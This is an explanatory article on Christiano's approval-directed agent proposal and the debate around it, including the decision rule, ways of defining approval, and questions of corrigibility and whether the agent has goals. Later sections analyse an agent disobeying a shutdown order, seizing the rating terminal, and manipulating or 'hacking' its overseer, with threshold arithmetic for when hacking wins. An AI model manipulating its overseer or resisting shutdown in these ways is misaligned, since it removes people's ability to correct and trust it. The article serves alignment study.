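# Approval-directed agents: Paul Christiano's proposal and the story of Hugh and Arthur

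## The proposal: Arthur does what Hugh would rate most highly

An approval-directed agent is an AI that picks the action its human overseer would rate highest on reflection. Paul Christiano proposed the idea in December 2014 and explained it through Hugh, a human, and Arthur, the agent that works for him. Christiano researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and was at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him.

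The proposal departs from the usual picture of an advanced AI as a goal-directed agent. Such an agent has a utility function, which measures how good a state of the world is, and it picks the action whose outcome it expects to score highest. There are good commercial reasons to build these agents, since they let people automate deciding what to do as well as doing it.

In 2014, people worried that the makers of such machines would get the measure slightly wrong. A weak agent with a slightly wrong goal is a nuisance until somebody fixes it, but a very capable one finds the state of the world that scores highest by its measure, and in reaching that state people may lose everything the measure leaves out. Nick Bostrom discussed the problem at length in his book *Superintelligence*, and *AI Risk Intro 2: Solving the Problem* likewise says that trying to maximise a goal that does not perfectly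 match what humans want can end very badly. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that humans control their environment because they can devise tools and strategies, and that a system smarter than the best human minds would probably devise its own.

Christiano shared the worry but questioned the assumption that the only response was to find a goal humans could accept. *Recent AI safety work*, a short round-up of his writing from that period, lists approval-directed agents first among his ideas for building useful agents without goals, a line of reasoning he called very promising.

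Christiano posted the essay on the blogging site Medium on 1 December 2014. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, his index of his posts on the explanatory website Arbital, lists it once, as "Approval directed agents", with no separate "overview" and "details" posts. The essay contains both kinds of material, with the details under a heading that puts "implementation" in scare quotes. In November 2018 the essay reappeared on the forum LessWrong, in a sequence of posts about iterated amplification, Christiano's later scheme for training AI systems. It opened the part on basic intuitions, which, according to the note at its head, may matter more than the scheme itself.

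### The decision rule

*Approval directed agents*, Arbital's full copy of the 2014 essay, describes the rule in two steps. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Write R(a) for Hugh's considered rating of an action a, the score he would settle on after thinking about it at length, whether or not anyone ever asks him. Arthur's choice is then

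a* = the action a that maximises E[R(a)],

where E stands for the average over everything Arthur is unsure of, including what Hugh would say. A goal-directed agent with utility function U would instead choose the a that maximises E[U(outcome of a)]. Both agents maximise something, so the difference is easy to miss. The goal-directed agent asks which outcome is best and works back to an action. Arthur asks which action Hugh would approve of. Outcomes still count, because Hugh ought to rate an action more highly when he expects better consequences from it. But the judgement about consequences is Hugh's.

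Arthur may lose chess games that he could have won, even though, as far as he can tell, no other procedure could pick actions that Hugh rates more highly. Suppose Arthur can see that giving up his queen wins the game in thirty moves, but Hugh would think the sacrifice was a blunder even after hours at the board. A goal-directed player would give up the queen, while Arthur would play a move that looks sounder to Hugh. Christiano also uses chess as an example, noting that an optimal player should make moves that are actually good, whatever Hugh thinks of them.

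Arthur does not need to contain a copy of Hugh. A reader of *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur would differ from an upload, a complete emulation of Hugh's mind that decides things faster. Christiano replied that Arthur no more simulates Hugh than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. Each makes predictions as well as its abilities allow, so somebody could build a crude Arthur right away and improve it later. With unlimited computing power, Arthur would come to resemble an emulation of Hugh with endless time and help.

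In *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay on Arbital, Christiano restated the rule as choosing the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which the human operator would consider that action good "upon reflection". He added that formally defining V requires formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection", which he did not supply.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, notes the gap and offers a model. After the agent acts, the overseer observes the action, and perhaps some of its effects, and computes a reward R. Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, so that the rewards set proper incentives. The agent picks the action that maximises E[R | a], the reward it should expect on learning that it has taken a. It could instead maximise E[R | do(a)], which counts only what the action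 causes.

The two quantities differ in Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Leaving the thousand is good evidence that the million is there, but does not cause it to be there. Philosophers have argued for decades about which of these facts should guide the player. Oesterheld shows that the agent's way of computing expectations determines the choice if the overseer judges by the results, while the overseer's way determines it if the overseer judges by the action alone. Christiano, in a comment that Oesterheld cites, treated it as crucial that the overseer looks only at the action. In his version, then, Hugh's way of computing expectations determines what Arthur chooses.

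Approval is one of several signals that could guide an agent's actions. In a later post on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer. He called all three act-based agents because they work from what the user wants done now rather than from the user's ultimate aims.

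### Why Hugh would want such an agent

Arthur takes an action only if Hugh could see that it is good and Arthur can tell that Hugh would see it. The weaker of these two abilities therefore limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. If Hugh is the weaker, Arthur's extra cleverness goes unused, as with the queen, and if Arthur is the weaker, he misjudges what Hugh would say. This makes Arthur seem of little use, and Christiano himself asked why Hugh would not just do the work.

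Christiano's first answer is that the approach saves Hugh labour. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and spend his actual time on the beach. Christiano observed that in many cases this is the whole point of automation.

Christiano's other answers concern how capable Hugh is when he rates. Arthur relies on the ratings a hypothetical Hugh would give, and this Hugh can think about a single decision for far longer than would make sense if he had to make it himself. He can have powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate much smaller decisions. In chess, he could rate the program's choices about which lines of play to explore next, without rating Arthur's moves at all. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and the hypothetical Hugh considers each one in depth, Christiano argued, the whole system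 can be much smarter than Hugh. Hugh's abilities can also grow in stages, with one Arthur helping to oversee a more capable successor.

How much these answers help also depends on how well Arthur can predict Hugh's judgement. Four of the five raise the limit set by Hugh's judgement, but not the limit set by Arthur's ability to predict it. A Hugh with a supercomputer and fifty years to think would have excellent judgement, but he doesn't exist, so Arthur must guess what he would say. The more capable the imagined Hugh is, the less evidence Arthur has about his opinions.

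A 2026 post, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, argues that Hugh could neither supply enough evaluations nor judge every plan. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is another name for Christiano's later training scheme. The post's author doubts that the scheme would work well but thinks there may be something to approval-direction.) One person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so an AI doing the work of many people would need billions or trillions of evaluations, more than any workforce could supply. Part of the AI would have to learn to evaluate plans in Hugh's place, and its evaluations may drift away from his. A faithful imitation of Hugh would also lack any knowledge he lacks, so if the AI were inventing new nanotechnology, the imitation couldn't evaluate a plan framed in terms that no living person understands.

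Towards the end of the essay, Christiano listed three big concerns. The first was whether an approval-directed agent is generally as useful as a goal-directed one, or only when its overseer is extremely powerful. He did not think he had settled this question, but he described himself as cautiously optimistic.

### Three ways to define approval

To build Arthur, a programmer has to turn "what Hugh would say" into something a machine can compute. Christiano set aside how a sophisticated AI works inside by assuming that a black box did the hard part, and asked what the programmer would have to give it. He considered three kinds of black box, from the most convenient to the least.

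In the convenient case, the box can interpret ordinary language and assign a probability to any sentence. The programmer then writes a question asking what score between 0 and 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and could take a few hours over his answer. The program poses this question for every available action and takes the action with the highest expected answer. To upgrade the overseer, the programmer edits the question to name, say, Hugh and a team of advisers. Such a box was hypothetical in 2014. Present-day language models can at least respond to the question, though their answers are still guesses about what Hugh would say.

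The limit of a few hours in that question matters because, as Christiano pointed out, the answer to "What would I say if I thought for a very long time?" might be strange. A person who reflected for long enough, or who realised he was in a thought experiment, might stop caring about the real world or conclude that he was living in a simulation. This is less likely if he thinks for a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, and his answer is easier to predict.

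At the opposite extreme from ordinary language, the box handles only perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The programmer must then define Hugh's approval on reflection as an algorithm. Christiano had sketched such definitions elsewhere and was hesitant about them, but he found it promising that one could make any progress under so strict a limit. He expected real systems to fall between the two extremes, sharing some concepts with their makers and lacking others. *Abstract approval-direction* explains further why precision is hard. A machine has to get from raw data to the idea of a particular person before it can pick out "the operator". It also has to work out what a fallible mind would conclude if it made no mistakes in order to pick out "reflection", which Christiano called a tricky philosophical problem.

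The remaining box can only learn from examples. It takes labelled cases and predicts the label of a new one, so Hugh's ratings themselves have to convey what approval is. Here Christiano described a loop:

1. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two things: what his sensors will report at each time step, and how much approval each possible action would earn at that step.
2. At step T he takes the action with the highest expected approval for step T.
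3. The clock moves on by one, and he records the new observation.
4. Hugh may enter a rating, if he wants to. It can be for any time step and any action, including one that Arthur did not take.
5. Arthur updates his model, and the loop starts again.

Because the ratings are optional, Arthur may take most steps without receiving one. At each step, he acts on his prediction of the rating Hugh will give if Hugh gives one. Arthur's current actions can affect Hugh's later ratings, which raises worries about manipulation. Christiano was less comfortable with this version than with the others, and would not have used it where the stakes were high. He suggested giving Arthur facts about approval in addition to the sample ratings, which would move the design partway back towards an explicit definition.

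A simple version of this idea was already feasible in 2014. Christiano had recently written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, using a rule of thumb that performed poorly. He noted that he could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his judgement. The program could then choose between using A, using B and asking him for more labels.

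Learning from examples looked like the least attractive option in 2014, but it later became the most relevant. In a note he later added to the essay, Christiano wrote that he thought the approach could work for AI systems that learn almost everything by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, and that such systems most resemble the third case. By the time of *Abstract approval-direction*, he preferred learning from labelled examples. Because the labels come from real people who have actually reflected, this approach doesn't require defining "the operator" and "reflection" in the abstract. It does require the reflection to take place. Christiano had in mind exchanges of perhaps a week between humans and existing AI systems, and he left open whether that would inform the humans well enough to judge.

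### How Hugh should rate

Even with a perfect definition of approval, Hugh must still choose how to use the scale. The simplest policy is to rate the best action 1 and every other action 0. This would be enough if Arthur always knew exactly what Hugh would say, and Arthur would in effect be carrying out Hugh's instructions. Usually Arthur does not know, and Arbital's text gives an example of how the simple policy then goes wrong.

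Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If the bridge is sound, Hugh would rate driving 1 and staying put 0. If it is unsound, he would rate driving 0 and staying put 1. The expected rating is therefore 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for staying put, so Arthur drives, despite the 1% chance that the bridge will collapse. This happens without anyone misjudging a fact, because the expected ratings reflect how likely each action is to be best but not how bad it would be to choose wrongly.

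Christiano offered two remedies. In the first, Hugh rates actions by what was best *ex ante*, given what Arthur knew when he chose. If a 1% chance of collapse is too high, driving earns a poor rating even when Hugh knows the bridge would have held. It earns a good rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. In the second, Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes, with a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for needless caution. Christiano gave the 1% and the ratings of 1 and 0, but no figures for these penalties. The 0.995 below is an illustration.

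| Hugh's policy | Arthur's action | Rating if the bridge is sound (99%) | Rating if it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | Stay put | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings follow the stakes | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ratings follow the stakes | Stay put | 0.995 | 1 | 0.99505 |

Arthur now stays put, by a narrow margin. The ratings for driving are the same under both policies, because Hugh already gives a collapse 0, the lowest rating on the scale. He can only rate needless caution higher, and he has to rate it very high. A rating of 0.95 may sound lenient, but it would give staying put an expected rating of 0.9505, and Arthur would still drive. With these odds, Arthur stops at the bridge only if the penalty for a collapse is more than 99 times the penalty for needless caution.

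There is a general reason why ratings that follow the stakes work. Suppose Hugh rates each action by its expected utility in the light of all he knows, and he knows everything Arthur knows and more. Arthur cannot see Hugh's extra information, so he averages over what it might be, and the average is just the expected utility of the action given what Arthur knows:

E[ E[U | a, Hugh's information] | a, Arthur's information ] = E[U | a, Arthur's information].

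If Hugh's ratings reflect how good or bad each action would be, Arthur weighs the risks sensibly on his own evidence when he predicts the average rating. If Hugh instead rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the average is just the probability that an action is the best one, regardless of how large the possible loss is. Oesterheld's model assumes the better policy, in which the overseer always rewards the agent with an estimate of expected utility.

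Christiano thought that Hugh should probably apply both remedies, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities Arthur was considering. For that, Hugh might need a lot of time to study Arthur's reasoning, or Arthur might have to keep his reasoning in a form that Hugh can follow. Christiano called such details "illustrative at best". One is a practical rule that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes give the top rating to stopping and asking the real Hugh, even when Arthur has correctly worked out what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when he is sure of the answer but wrong.

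## Claimed advantages over agents with goals, and the objections

An approval-directed agent may lose chess games it could have won, but Christiano claimed four advantages for it: people can define approval more easily than a goal, the design commits them to less, their mistakes do less damage, and the agent accepts correction. All four depend on Arthur having no internal goals of his own. Christiano thought the most important question to take up next was probably whether anyone could build such an agent.

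### Approval is easier to define

To give a machine a goal, its makers need some account of which futures are good. Nobody can write a full account, so the proposals Christiano finds most credible use what Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means describing how to tell what is good instead of saying directly what it is. A programmer might, for example, define a good future as one that people would like on reflection. In his later essay on Arbital, Christiano pointed out that this would take a great deal of reflection. The future may last billions of years and contain worlds as alien to us as we would be to the first farmers. To judge it, people would have to learn more than humanity knows now, become far wiser and settle every open question about what they value.

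Judging a single action is easier. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. With enough reflection, people could find out which. But to get an approval-directed AI to choose well, they only have to work out which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence and time to think. If that evidence makes box A 70% likely to hold the diamond, an overseer who has the same evidence and thinks for at least as long will also favour A. The overseer gains nothing by discovering that the diamond was in B, because the AI could not have known.

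So the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. Christiano thought this made a massive difference, because people could then carry out the reflection in the real world. The condition is still demanding, though. An overseer can review the evidence about two boxes in a minute, but a system that has read millions of documents has more evidence than anyone could review. A key question, according to Christiano, was whether AI assistants could help people understand everything their AI systems understand.

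Shorter reflection also leaves less room for the overseer's priorities to change. Christiano's earlier version of indirect normativity relied on a process of reflection he called "truly outlandish", and he considered the danger much more severe there than for an Arthur who predicts a few hours of thought at a desk. But he expected Arthur to move beyond that level, and wanted the overseer and the agent to grow in parallel until they reached the ideal that indirect normativity aims at. He thought this would work if simple overseers approved of moving to more powerful ones and could recognise a real improvement. Small changes are easier to predict than one large change, and each overseer has stronger assistants to help with the next step. Even so, a series of changes that each look harmless could end with an overseer the original Hugh would have rejected.

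When the essay appeared in 2014, a commenter objected that people approve of an action in a situation because of what it is for, not for the action itself. If Arthur proposes to move his foot, Hugh can think for hours without forming a view, and the movement may be the first step towards releasing a nanovirus. By this argument, the proposal only moves the difficulty of specifying Hugh's values. Christiano agreed that Hugh must reason about how well actions serve his goals, but replied that the proposal was meant to move the difficulty into the AI's predictions of what Hugh would approve of.

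The move helps if a machine can learn to predict people more easily than programmers can write down what people value. In another exchange, Christiano discussed a user who tells an AI to paint all the cars pink. The AI treats the request as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, and the wish for pink cars is only one consideration among many. If people reject plans with huge side effects, the AI can learn to avoid such plans without a special rule. The critic he was answering did not expect this to be easy to learn. *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's page of notes on the debate, quotes a similar complaint that appeals to predicting humans may be "sweeping the same unsolved issues under the rug".

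Christiano thought that even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. Rules like these will not settle hard cases. But a goal-directed agent needs the same knowledge of what people want, and that knowledge has to be right about whole futures, not just single actions.

### Less is locked in

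An AI with the wrong goal may never correct it, because any change would be a loss when judged by that goal. Christiano worried that less obvious design choices could be locked in the same way, such as the AI's decision theory (its rule for choosing under uncertainty) and its prior (the probabilities it starts from before seeing any evidence). With many decision theories and priors, an agent will conclude that it should keep the one it has, so an agent that starts with a bad one may never replace it.

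Arthur's makers commit to much less than the makers of an agent with goals. If the best available decision theory leads to a repugnant action in some case, Hugh will give that action a low rating, and Arthur will do something else. Arthur doesn't need a utility function that puts a number on every outcome, and nobody has to settle how he should treat infinities or tiny chances of vast rewards until a real decision depends on it. He needs a way to assign probabilities, but he won't try to make future AI systems share it unless Hugh would approve. With Hugh's approval, Arthur can change his reasoning, his decision procedure and even his overseer.

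A provisional choice can still do harm before anyone corrects it. Philosophers have already found surprising traps, such as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. An agent without a well-founded decision theory might fall into a trap that nobody has found yet. Christiano granted that this argument had some merit, but he thought humans might handle such problems about as badly as an act-based AI would, so people could study them separately from the development of AI. This is less reassuring if the AI makes far more decisions than people can review.

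According to Oesterheld, the claim about decision theory holds only if Hugh rates Arthur's action without seeing its outcome. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the player's choice counts as evidence about the closed box, taking that box alone is worth $900,000 on average, and taking both is worth $101,000. If only the effects of the choice count, taking both is always worth $1,000 more. If Hugh counts evidence and rates the action without seeing the money, he gives taking one box the higher rating, and Arthur takes one box whichever way he calculates himself. But if Hugh sees the money first, his rating reflects the winnings, so Arthur must decide for himself whether his choice is evidence about them, and he takes both boxes if he counts only effects.

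Designers who want to leave such judgements to the overseer must therefore have him rate actions before he makes new observations of the world. Oesterheld notes that this makes the ratings less accurate and may slow learning. It also conflicts with one of Christiano's suggestions for making Hugh a better judge, which was to let him rate actions in hindsight. Hindsight would improve Hugh's ratings in ordinary cases, but the decision theory built into Arthur would again affect Arthur's choices.

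The freedom to change overseers also carries a risk. After the essay reappeared in 2018, a commenter warned that the new overseer might be a manipulator who had talked Hugh into handing over control. The commenter suggested that the AI should probably never change its overseer, or should do so only if an outside observer approved. Such a rule might be safer, but it would also be a form of lock-in.

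### Mistakes are mild

Suppose Hugh is apathetic and evaluates proposed actions only superficially. If he had written a goal that carelessly, a capable agent would pursue it as effectively as it could and have a reason to hide the problem from him. Christiano expected that Arthur would instead just act half-heartedly, and that Hugh would soon notice unless he had deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake. Similarly, if Hugh underestimated Arthur's intelligence, some of it would be wasted, and people could fix that by trial and error.

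Christiano later argued that many interpretations of what people want, though not exactly right, would lead an AI to behave well enough. He pictured them as a massive crater around the right interpretation. An AI with only the vaguest understanding of humans could guess that its user would not approve of an action that kills him. Anywhere in the crater, the AI would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating him, and Christiano expected these habits to lead it to the right behaviour eventually.

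Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this optimism. According to Christiano, he argued that a system trained to predict Hugh might conclude that Hugh approves of whatever maximises expected utility. The system would then have to fill in what Hugh counts as utility and how he reasons about what would happen if he acted differently, and its answers would not exactly match Hugh's. The action that scored best by those answers might kill Hugh or do something else irreversible, and the system would still predict that he approved.

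Christiano was unpersuaded because any human would find this prediction comically bad. The dispute is therefore about how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that it might look so obviously bad to us partly because we are humans predicting humans.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the same post, objected to the way Arthur searches for actions. If an AI chose from roughly the same range of actions as humans do, actions close to good-enough ones might also be good. But Arthur looks for the action with the highest predicted rating. A model of Hugh can be right about almost every action and still overrate a few terrible ones, and a search for the highest rating tends to find those few. Carey's objection is stronger than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because it applies even if the model is generally right about Hugh.

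The alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo later debated how much harm small errors do in training. Shah pointed to a boat-racing game in which an agent had learned to go round in circles to collect points. A person rating its actions would not have approved of the circling. He thought small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, but small errors in approval are unlikely to. Ngo replied that approval has to do the same job as a reward for the agent to be useful. An overseer who approves of actions because he expects them to lead to more berries will, for the same reason, also approve of gaining power and resources. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove once he saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries.

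Approval therefore gives the most protection when the overseer considers what the agent is doing as well as what it will achieve. *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method that relies on an overseer's approval, describes the extreme case of an overseer who judges only by outcomes. This overseer lets events play out in the real environment, observes the final reward, and does the same calculations as ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The method then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same risks.

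Christiano also described a serious mistake, in which Hugh accidentally specifies some other intelligent overseer. According to Arbital's text of the 2014 essay, that overseer has a reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because Hugh would otherwise find the bug and fix it. Christiano thought a failed attempt to specify Hugh would probably not specify another mind of Hugh's ability. He was less sure when Arthur learns from examples, because somebody else might be able to enter the ratings.

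### Arthur accepts correction and shutdown

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Goal-directed agents tend to resist this, since an agent that is off cannot pursue its goal. Christiano argued that corrigible behaviour seems to follow almost immediately from an approval-directed design. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky, in which an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything it contains. Hugh would not approve, so Arthur does not do it. Hugh might decide on reflection that Arthur should go ahead, but he should approve only if he believed that Arthur was close to perfect, had good grounds for its confidence, and faced a sufficiently urgent case. Christiano considered these exactly the conditions under which an AI should do something so drastic.

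Christiano treated shutdown in the same way. In his example, Hugh has firmly told Arthur to turn off, but Arthur believes he could serve Hugh better by continuing to run. If Hugh rewards shutting down, Arthur shuts down. Hugh might make reasonable exceptions for extreme cases in which Arthur has good information.

However, those exceptions make Arthur's obedience less certain than it looks. Arthur acts on his prediction of Hugh's considered rating, which may differ from the order Hugh has just given. If Arthur wrongly predicts that Hugh, after a few hours' thought, would be glad Arthur had stayed on, he will disobey an order to shut down. Hugh can reduce this risk by rating shutdown highly in nearly all circumstances, much as he should reward Arthur for asking him when the stakes are high. Arthur would then have to misjudge Hugh badly before he ignored an order, whereas a smaller error would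 be enough if Hugh rated each case purely on its merits.

Christiano thought a question about "responsible self-doubt" remained open. A reasoner can, in some sense, recognise that its own reasoning may be flawed and so act conservatively. Arthur instead acts conservatively because Hugh would want him to, which means Hugh has to do the doubting. Christiano found the question somewhat promising but did not make it a priority.

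### Whether Arthur has goals after all

IssaRice notes two objections to the claim that Arthur has no goals. Some sceptics argue that maximising approval is itself a goal, while others expect goal-directed parts to develop inside Arthur and eventually take control.

Ngo gave a mathematical argument that bears on whether approval is just another goal. Write M(s, a) for the rating of action a in situation s, and s′ for the situation that follows. Now define a reward

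r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step's reward relative to the present one. An agent that maximises its total reward over time, weighted in this way, picks the same actions as an agent that maximises M at every step, because the subtracted term cancels the value of everything that comes later. Any approval-directed agent therefore behaves like a goal-directed agent with a suitable reward. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that this proves too much. The same formula works for ratings chosen at random, and an agent that follows random ratings is not seeking power. To show that approval is dangerous, a critic has to say something about how the overseer arrives at his ratings.

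The objection that Arthur may have goals internally is harder to dismiss. Arthur has to predict Hugh, and he might choose calculations because they help him do so, which would make accurate prediction his goal. Since Hugh is intelligent and makes plans, predicting him may require planning machinery as powerful as the kind that worried people in the first place. Christiano set out a version of this argument, as he understood it from Yudkowsky, and judged it mostly right. In its most pessimistic form, the argument is that a brute-force search for a good predictor will produce such machinery even if nobody builds it deliberately, and that nobody will understand how it works.

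Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. If Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly add up to behaviour he would approve of, just as steps that each serve a goal add up to pursuit of the goal. The later essay on Arbital makes this more exact. Designers could choose every internal decision for its effect on V(a), the score of Arthur's final action, but Christiano preferred to give each internal decision i its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the options for that decision as V ranks final actions. In practice, the Vᵢ might be crude. Backpropagation, which works out how each part of a neural network should change, amounts to a simple rule linking Vᵢ to V. If such rules are too crude, the system may in effect optimise V(a) throughout.

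Even that did not seem disastrous to Christiano. A harmful action would score badly, so a faulty form of goal pursuit inside Arthur would have to cause irreversible trouble while he was choosing a single action. The only way Christiano suggested this might happen was extortion. Somebody might run many copies of the unit that manages the AI's memory in settings that reward forgetting, to pressure the unit into forgetting a critical fact. He did not take this possibility very seriously.

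An approval-directed agent can't base every step on approval. A program moves data from register A to register B because that is the next instruction. If it first had to decide whether Hugh would approve, that decision would also involve moving data between registers, which would require another decision, and so on forever. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs don't consult their goals at this level either. Both kinds follow instructions and simple rules of thumb, which a programmer or a learning process selected because they tend to produce good results. A commenter in 2014 thought that each level could solve the problem for the level above but would then face the same problem itself. The reply was that the problem arises only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one.

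Nobody has shown that designers can meet this condition in a capable system. Christiano noted that approval-directed parts may be harder to build because examples of what a user approves of are far scarcer than examples of one thing leading to another. In the comments on his essay, he said his largest concern was that approval-directed behaviour in the whole might emerge less reliably from approval-directed parts than goal-directed behaviour does from goal-directed parts.

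Human psychology offers some evidence that imagined approval can guide an intelligent mind. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because somebody he greatly admires values it. Alex would love that person's praise and might be confident of winning it by a trick. Yet the plan seems bad to him as soon as he considers it, because he imagines what his idol would think of it now. Imagined approval thus guides his thinking as well as his final choice, although a stronger motive may outweigh it. The post does not explain how to build a mind that works this way. A commenter added that if imagined approval diverges from what is actually good, there may be no feedback to correct it.

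Arthur would also have to stay approval-directed as he changed. A goal-directed agent that wants X generally wants to keep wanting X. Arthur has no such built-in stability, and his stability depends on Hugh's, because Hugh decides which changes to Arthur's decision-making to approve. Christiano expected overseers to become wiser while their values stayed the same. He also accepted that an agent made of many approval-directed parts might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and called this "a feature, not a bug". It would let the whole agent be smarter than Hugh, but Hugh would then be approving only the individual steps, not the decision they add up to.

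In 2014, Christiano thought that black-box search probably could not produce approval-directed agents. Such a search tests many agents and selects among them by their behaviour, with little insight into how they work. Data on approval would be scarce, and the selected agent would probably be internally optimised to pursue whatever measure of approval-direction the search used. It might also behave differently outside the tests, just as humans do not reliably maximise reproduction even though evolution selected them for it.

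Christiano later withdrew this conclusion in a note added to the essay. He had come to believe that people could probably build approval-directed agents using powerful black-box search or gradient descent, and his main priority was to handle that case or understand exactly what the obstacle was. He did not explain in the note how to overcome the difficulties he had listed. Shah and Ngo disagreed about the value of approval ratings, but they agreed that a system trained on ratings of single steps may still learn to reason about long-term consequences.

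## Whether Arthur would manipulate Hugh

An agent that can reason about long-term consequences can also work out how to influence the person who rates it. Arthur might raise a rating by deceiving Hugh or by taking over the terminal where Hugh types his scores. In 2014 Christiano claimed that Arthur would not try to do either. The claim holds only in some cases, which we can identify with simple arithmetic.

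### The comparison with AIXI

Christiano claimed that the version of Arthur that learns approval from examples would not manipulate Hugh, and he contrasted this Arthur with AIXI. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most total reward. Because it aims at the reward signal itself, it would take control of the signal if it could. In Arbital's text of the essay, a clever enough Arthur also learns that his approval is whatever Hugh later enters, but "unlike AIXI, Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

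A commenter on LessWrong thought this Arthur looked a lot like an AIXI that plans only one step ahead and so maximises only the next reward. Such an agent might learn that a certain action would seize the approval terminal and enter a perfect score, and then take that action. Christiano answered that a one-step AIXI is much less frightening than the usual kind, because it attempts a takeover only if it can finish in a single step. He agreed that it would still behave badly in some cases, and that an Arthur who learns from examples has the same problem.

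The commenter replied that a step may last longer than the designers intend. If an action cut the connection between Arthur and the terminal, Arthur could take as long as he liked to gain access to the terminal and enter the top score for the action that began the attack. Whether that counts as one step depends on the model of approval Arthur has learned. The commenter also imagined an argument that would give Hugh alien values, and with them a high opinion of Arthur, as soon as he read it. The commenter expected Arthur to show Hugh this argument, as a one-step AIXI would.

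Christiano's defence was that an action can affect Arthur's score in two ways. It settles which rating counts, and it may also change the ratings themselves. A one-step AIXI takes both effects into account, whereas Arthur considers only the first. In Christiano's example, doing X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates Y 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh would normally give X a rating of 0.5 (a figure chosen here for illustration), the ratings are:

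| What Arthur does | Hugh's rating of X | Hugh's rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A one-step reward maximiser that would get a reward of 0.7 for doing X and 0.6 for doing Y does X. Arthur instead compares both actions under the same expectation about Hugh's ratings. Whatever he believes about Hugh's mood, he expects Hugh to rate Y 0.1 higher than X, so he does Y. He gains nothing by putting Hugh in a generous mood, because that raises the rating of every action equally.

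Christiano noted that this works only if Hugh rates some actions that Arthur did not take. If Hugh rated only the actions Arthur took, the data would contain 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, and Arthur could easily learn to prefer X.

The defence is weaker when an action changes Hugh's ranking as well as his mood. Christiano considered a choice between NULL, which does nothing, and HACK, which corrupts Hugh's judgement. He gave no numbers, but these will serve:

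| State of Hugh | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Not hacked | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hacked | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The one-step reward maximiser compares an unhacked Hugh's rating of NULL, 0.9, with a hacked Hugh's rating of HACK, 1.0, and hacks him. Arthur instead starts from p, the probability that Hugh is hacked when he gives his ratings, and compares

NULL: 0.9(1 − p) + 0.8p

HACK: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p.

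The two are equal at p = 0.8, so Arthur hacks Hugh only if he thinks it more than 80% likely that Hugh will be hacked. In general, the threshold is

p* = (n − h) / [(n − h) + (h′ − n′)],

where n and h are the unhacked Hugh's ratings of NULL and HACK, and n′ and h′ are the hacked Hugh's. A more thorough hack lowers the threshold. If the hacked Hugh rated NULL 0 instead of 0.8, Arthur would hack him at any p above about 0.44. (In his comment, Christiano attached the two probabilities to the wrong ratings. With his weights Arthur would hack only when p was low, which contradicts his own conclusion that Arthur hacks if p is high enough.)

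But p depends on what Arthur does, so his prediction can be self-fulfilling. If he is certain he will choose NULL, p is 0, NULL scores 0.9 and HACK scores 0.1, so he chooses NULL. If he is certain he will choose HACK, p is 1, HACK scores 1.0 and NULL scores 0.8, so he chooses HACK. Both expectations are consistent, and the decision rule doesn't favor the harmless one. Christiano admitted that it was hard to know what would happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine it. He still thought Arthur was a different kind of agent from AIXI, which in this example hacks Hugh every time.

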